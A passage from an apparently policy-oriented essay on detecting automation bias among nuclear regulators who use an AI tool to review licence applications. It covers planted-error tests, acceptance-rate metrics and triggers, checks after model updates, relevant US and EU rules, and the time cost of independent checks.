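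An agency could plant errors in the AI's output, for example by replacing a current temperature limit with an outdated one. To test for omission errors, it could temporarily withhold a correct flag. It could not responsibly alter a live application, because the application is part of the legal record. A coordinator outside the review would keep a sealed list of the changes to the AI's output and correct each one by a fixed date, well before the safety evaluation. The coordinator would also stop any question based on a planted error from going to the applicant.

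Staff should know that the agency runs such tests, though not when, and that it uses the results to judge the process, not to discipline individuals. Otherwise reviewers may spend their time looking for tricks in the output, or warn one another when they find one. The tests also take time from real reviews, and a mistake by the coordinator could put a false figure into a licence. The agency should practise the removal procedure on old applications first.

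Bahner's second group improved sharply after a single failure, so reviewers who learn that they missed a planted error in a blind test may search better afterwards. This effect also makes the test results unrepresentative of any branch that has no tests.

Planted errors that are too obvious don't test reviewers properly. Reviewers who catch every misspelled facility name may still miss an outdated limit. Someone who knows the technical area has to write the errors, and should base them on mistakes the tool has actually made.

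### Why a high acceptance rate proves nothing

The easiest thing to measure is how often reviewers accept the AI's statements. Let e be the share of statements that are wrong, r the share of correct statements that reviewers accept, and w the share of wrong statements that they accept. Then:

acceptance rate = (1 − e) × r + e × w

A rise in the rate at which reviewers accept an AI tool's statements can mean that the tool has improved or that reviewers are missing more of its errors, which is what the monitoring is supposed to detect. Suppose a tool is wrong 10 percent of the time, and reviewers accept 98 percent of its correct statements and 30 percent of its wrong ones, or 91 percent overall. The overall rate would rise to about 95 percent if the tool halved its errors. It would rise by the same amount if the tool had not changed but reviewers had begun accepting 64 percent of its wrong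 statements.

The acceptance rate also omits anything the tool did not report. In Fogliato's experiment, the two groups agreed with the AI on 91 and 89 percent of all findings. The gap was small because nearly nine in ten findings were unflagged. The effect of the order was clearer among the flagged ones.

Stein suggests tracking acceptance together with substantive changes, documented disagreements, depth of checking and detection of planted errors. Bahner's experiment provides some support for measuring depth of checking. On earlier faults, students who caught the false diagnosis had looked at 89 percent of the relevant readings, compared with 49 percent for those who followed it. But one in five of those who followed it had opened every reading needed to prove it wrong. Records of which documents a reviewer opened can therefore reveal a lack of checking, but not whether the checking worked.

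The trigger values below are illustrative. An agency would set its own after a few months of normal use.

| Measure | What a change could mean | Trigger for action |
|---|---|---|
| AI statements accepted unchanged | A better tool or less checking | Rise of 5 points: specialists recheck 50 accepted statements |
| AI statements changed in substance | A worse tool or more careful reviewers | Fall by half: same recheck |
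| Disagreements with a written reason | Errors in the tool, or reviewers' willingness to object | None in a branch for three months: interview the reviewers |
| Cited sources opened in safety-significant areas | Habituation | Below 80 percent: repeat the failure training |
| Correct flags dismissed | Under-reliance | More than 1 in 10: look for too many false findings |
| Planted errors missed | A rise in h0 | 10 or more out of 20: suspend the tool for that task |

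If reviewers normally miss 30 percent of planted errors, they will reach the last trigger, ten or more misses out of 20, by chance only about 5 percent of the time. If their miss rate doubles to 60 percent, they will reach it 87 percent of the time. If it rises to 45 percent, they will reach it only 41 percent of the time, so an agency should also add up the results over several rounds. It should report silent and wrong-statement tests separately, because people can improve at one and not the other.

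Suspending the tool affects only future reviews. The agency would also have to decide whether to reopen reviews completed since the last satisfactory test, starting with those where a missed deficiency could do the most harm.

### After each model change

When a new model changes the errors the tool makes, reviewers may keep trusting it as they did the old version. New instructions or a different document collection can have the same effects even with the same model.

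The National Academies recommend tracking software changes for unintended effects on people's work, asking users for feedback after updates, and keeping a repository of incidents. They also warn that a tool can become less accurate without any update if the material it receives changes. This could happen to a licensing tool when it receives the first uprate application that involves a new type of fuel.

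A regulator could keep a fixed set of old sections with known deficiencies and run every new version of the tool on them before release. It should run each section several times, since Everett's team found that the same case could produce different recommendations for different physicians. If the tool's miss rate or typical errors have changed, the regulator should repeat the planted-error tests with reviewers. It should also repeat them at intervals, even when the tool's scores have improved, because people may search less when the tool is better.

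The fixed set will gradually lose its value as developers adjust the tool to pass it. Adding newly discovered deficiencies each year would slow this down.

### What the rules require

The NRC already expects much of this from the companies it regulates. According to Stein, under NUREG-0711, its guide to reviewing human-factors programmes, the agency expects applicants to justify what they automate, assess the monitoring work this creates and show that operators can take over when automation fails. NUREG-0700 covers interface design, including how prominently interfaces present information and uncertainty. Stein mainly proposes that the NRC apply the same reasoning to its own reviews.

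*The Assurance of Human Computer Interfaces and Interactions* (2020), from Britain's ONR, proposes principles for inspectors who assess computer interfaces in licensees' safety cases. It warns that older human reliability methods can perform poorly for work with computers, so it asks for convincing evidence that designers have identified possible errors and reduced them. A regulator introducing an AI tool could ask its own developers for the same evidence.

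US agencies must also follow an April 2025 memorandum from the White House Office of Management and Budget. It classifies AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them, train their operators and provide human oversight. The memorandum gave agencies a year to put these practices in place.

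If reviewers gradually stop checking a chatbot that is meant only to support them, it becomes the real basis for their decisions, even though its official purpose has not changed. The agency could still argue that the chatbot is not a principal basis for any decision, but that may have been true only when it was introduced. Measuring h0 would therefore help show whether the rules for high-impact AI ought to apply.

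Flanders's plan for the NRC commits the agency to aligning with federal standards and using a recognised framework for managing AI risk. Adding the detection rate for planted errors would fill the gap in the plan's performance indicators.

The European Union's AI Act is unusual in naming automation bias. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, remain aware of their tendency to over-rely on it, and disregard or override its output. The Act originally applied this requirement to its listed high-risk uses from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing that date to as late as 2 December 2027, so an agency has to confirm which date applies. The list includes AI used as a safety component in critical infrastructure, but a tool that summarises licence applications does not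 obviously belong on it.

Neither Article 14 nor the US memorandum sets a minimum rate at which human overseers must catch errors. An agency could satisfy both with training, a manual and an override button, and still not know whether its reviewers notice when the tool is wrong.

### Whether independent checks cancel the time saved

The main objection to these safeguards is that a reviewer who must do the whole job before seeing the AI's answer saves no time. In Fogliato's experiment, both groups spent an average of about 190 seconds per image. Everett's physicians took only about a minute longer per case when they judged first, and the difference was not statistically significant. But those participants had to read the case or examine the image anyway. In licensing, much of the time saved would come from not reading everything, and reviewers would lose that saving if they had to make an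 independent judgement first.

Stein accepts this and would limit independent checks to conclusions that could seriously affect safety if they were wrong. Suppose the tool saves 30 percent of the time on a review of 120 areas of similar size. Requiring an unaided first judgement in 30 of them would lose a quarter of that saving, leaving 22.5 percent. Requiring it in all 120 would eliminate the saving, and the review could take longer than it would without the tool because reviewers would also have to compare their findings with the tool's.

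The limited version can also address most of the risk. In the earlier example with 100 minor deficiencies and one serious one, the serious deficiency accounted for about 91 percent of the possible increase in core damage frequency. If reviewers gave every deficiency the same effort, nearly all of their effort would go to the minor ones, which accounted for the other 9 percent.

That argument depends on knowing where the serious deficiencies could be. If the selection misses one in five of them, the checks cover about 73 percent of the risk instead of 91. The applicant's mistaken statement about the pump room's ventilation could keep that area off the list, just as it could put the area in Bin 1. A rule that covers only the AI's findings also leaves out any deficiency the tool missed, because there is no finding to check.

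The agency should therefore select areas rather than findings for independent judgement. Specialists should select them before the tool runs, using the plant's risk assessment to identify equipment whose failure matters most. Where two people already review an area, the second can make the independent judgement if they start from the application rather than from a draft based on the AI's answer. This takes less staff time than adding a reviewer, but more than having the second person read the draft.

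The agency could test its selection by having checkers review a random sample of the remaining areas unaided. Checking five per application would cover 100 areas after 20 applications. If the checkers found no serious overlooked deficiency, the rule of three would put the share of remaining areas with such a deficiency that an unaided check could find below about 3 percent. If they found several, the agency would know that its list of safety-significant areas was too short.
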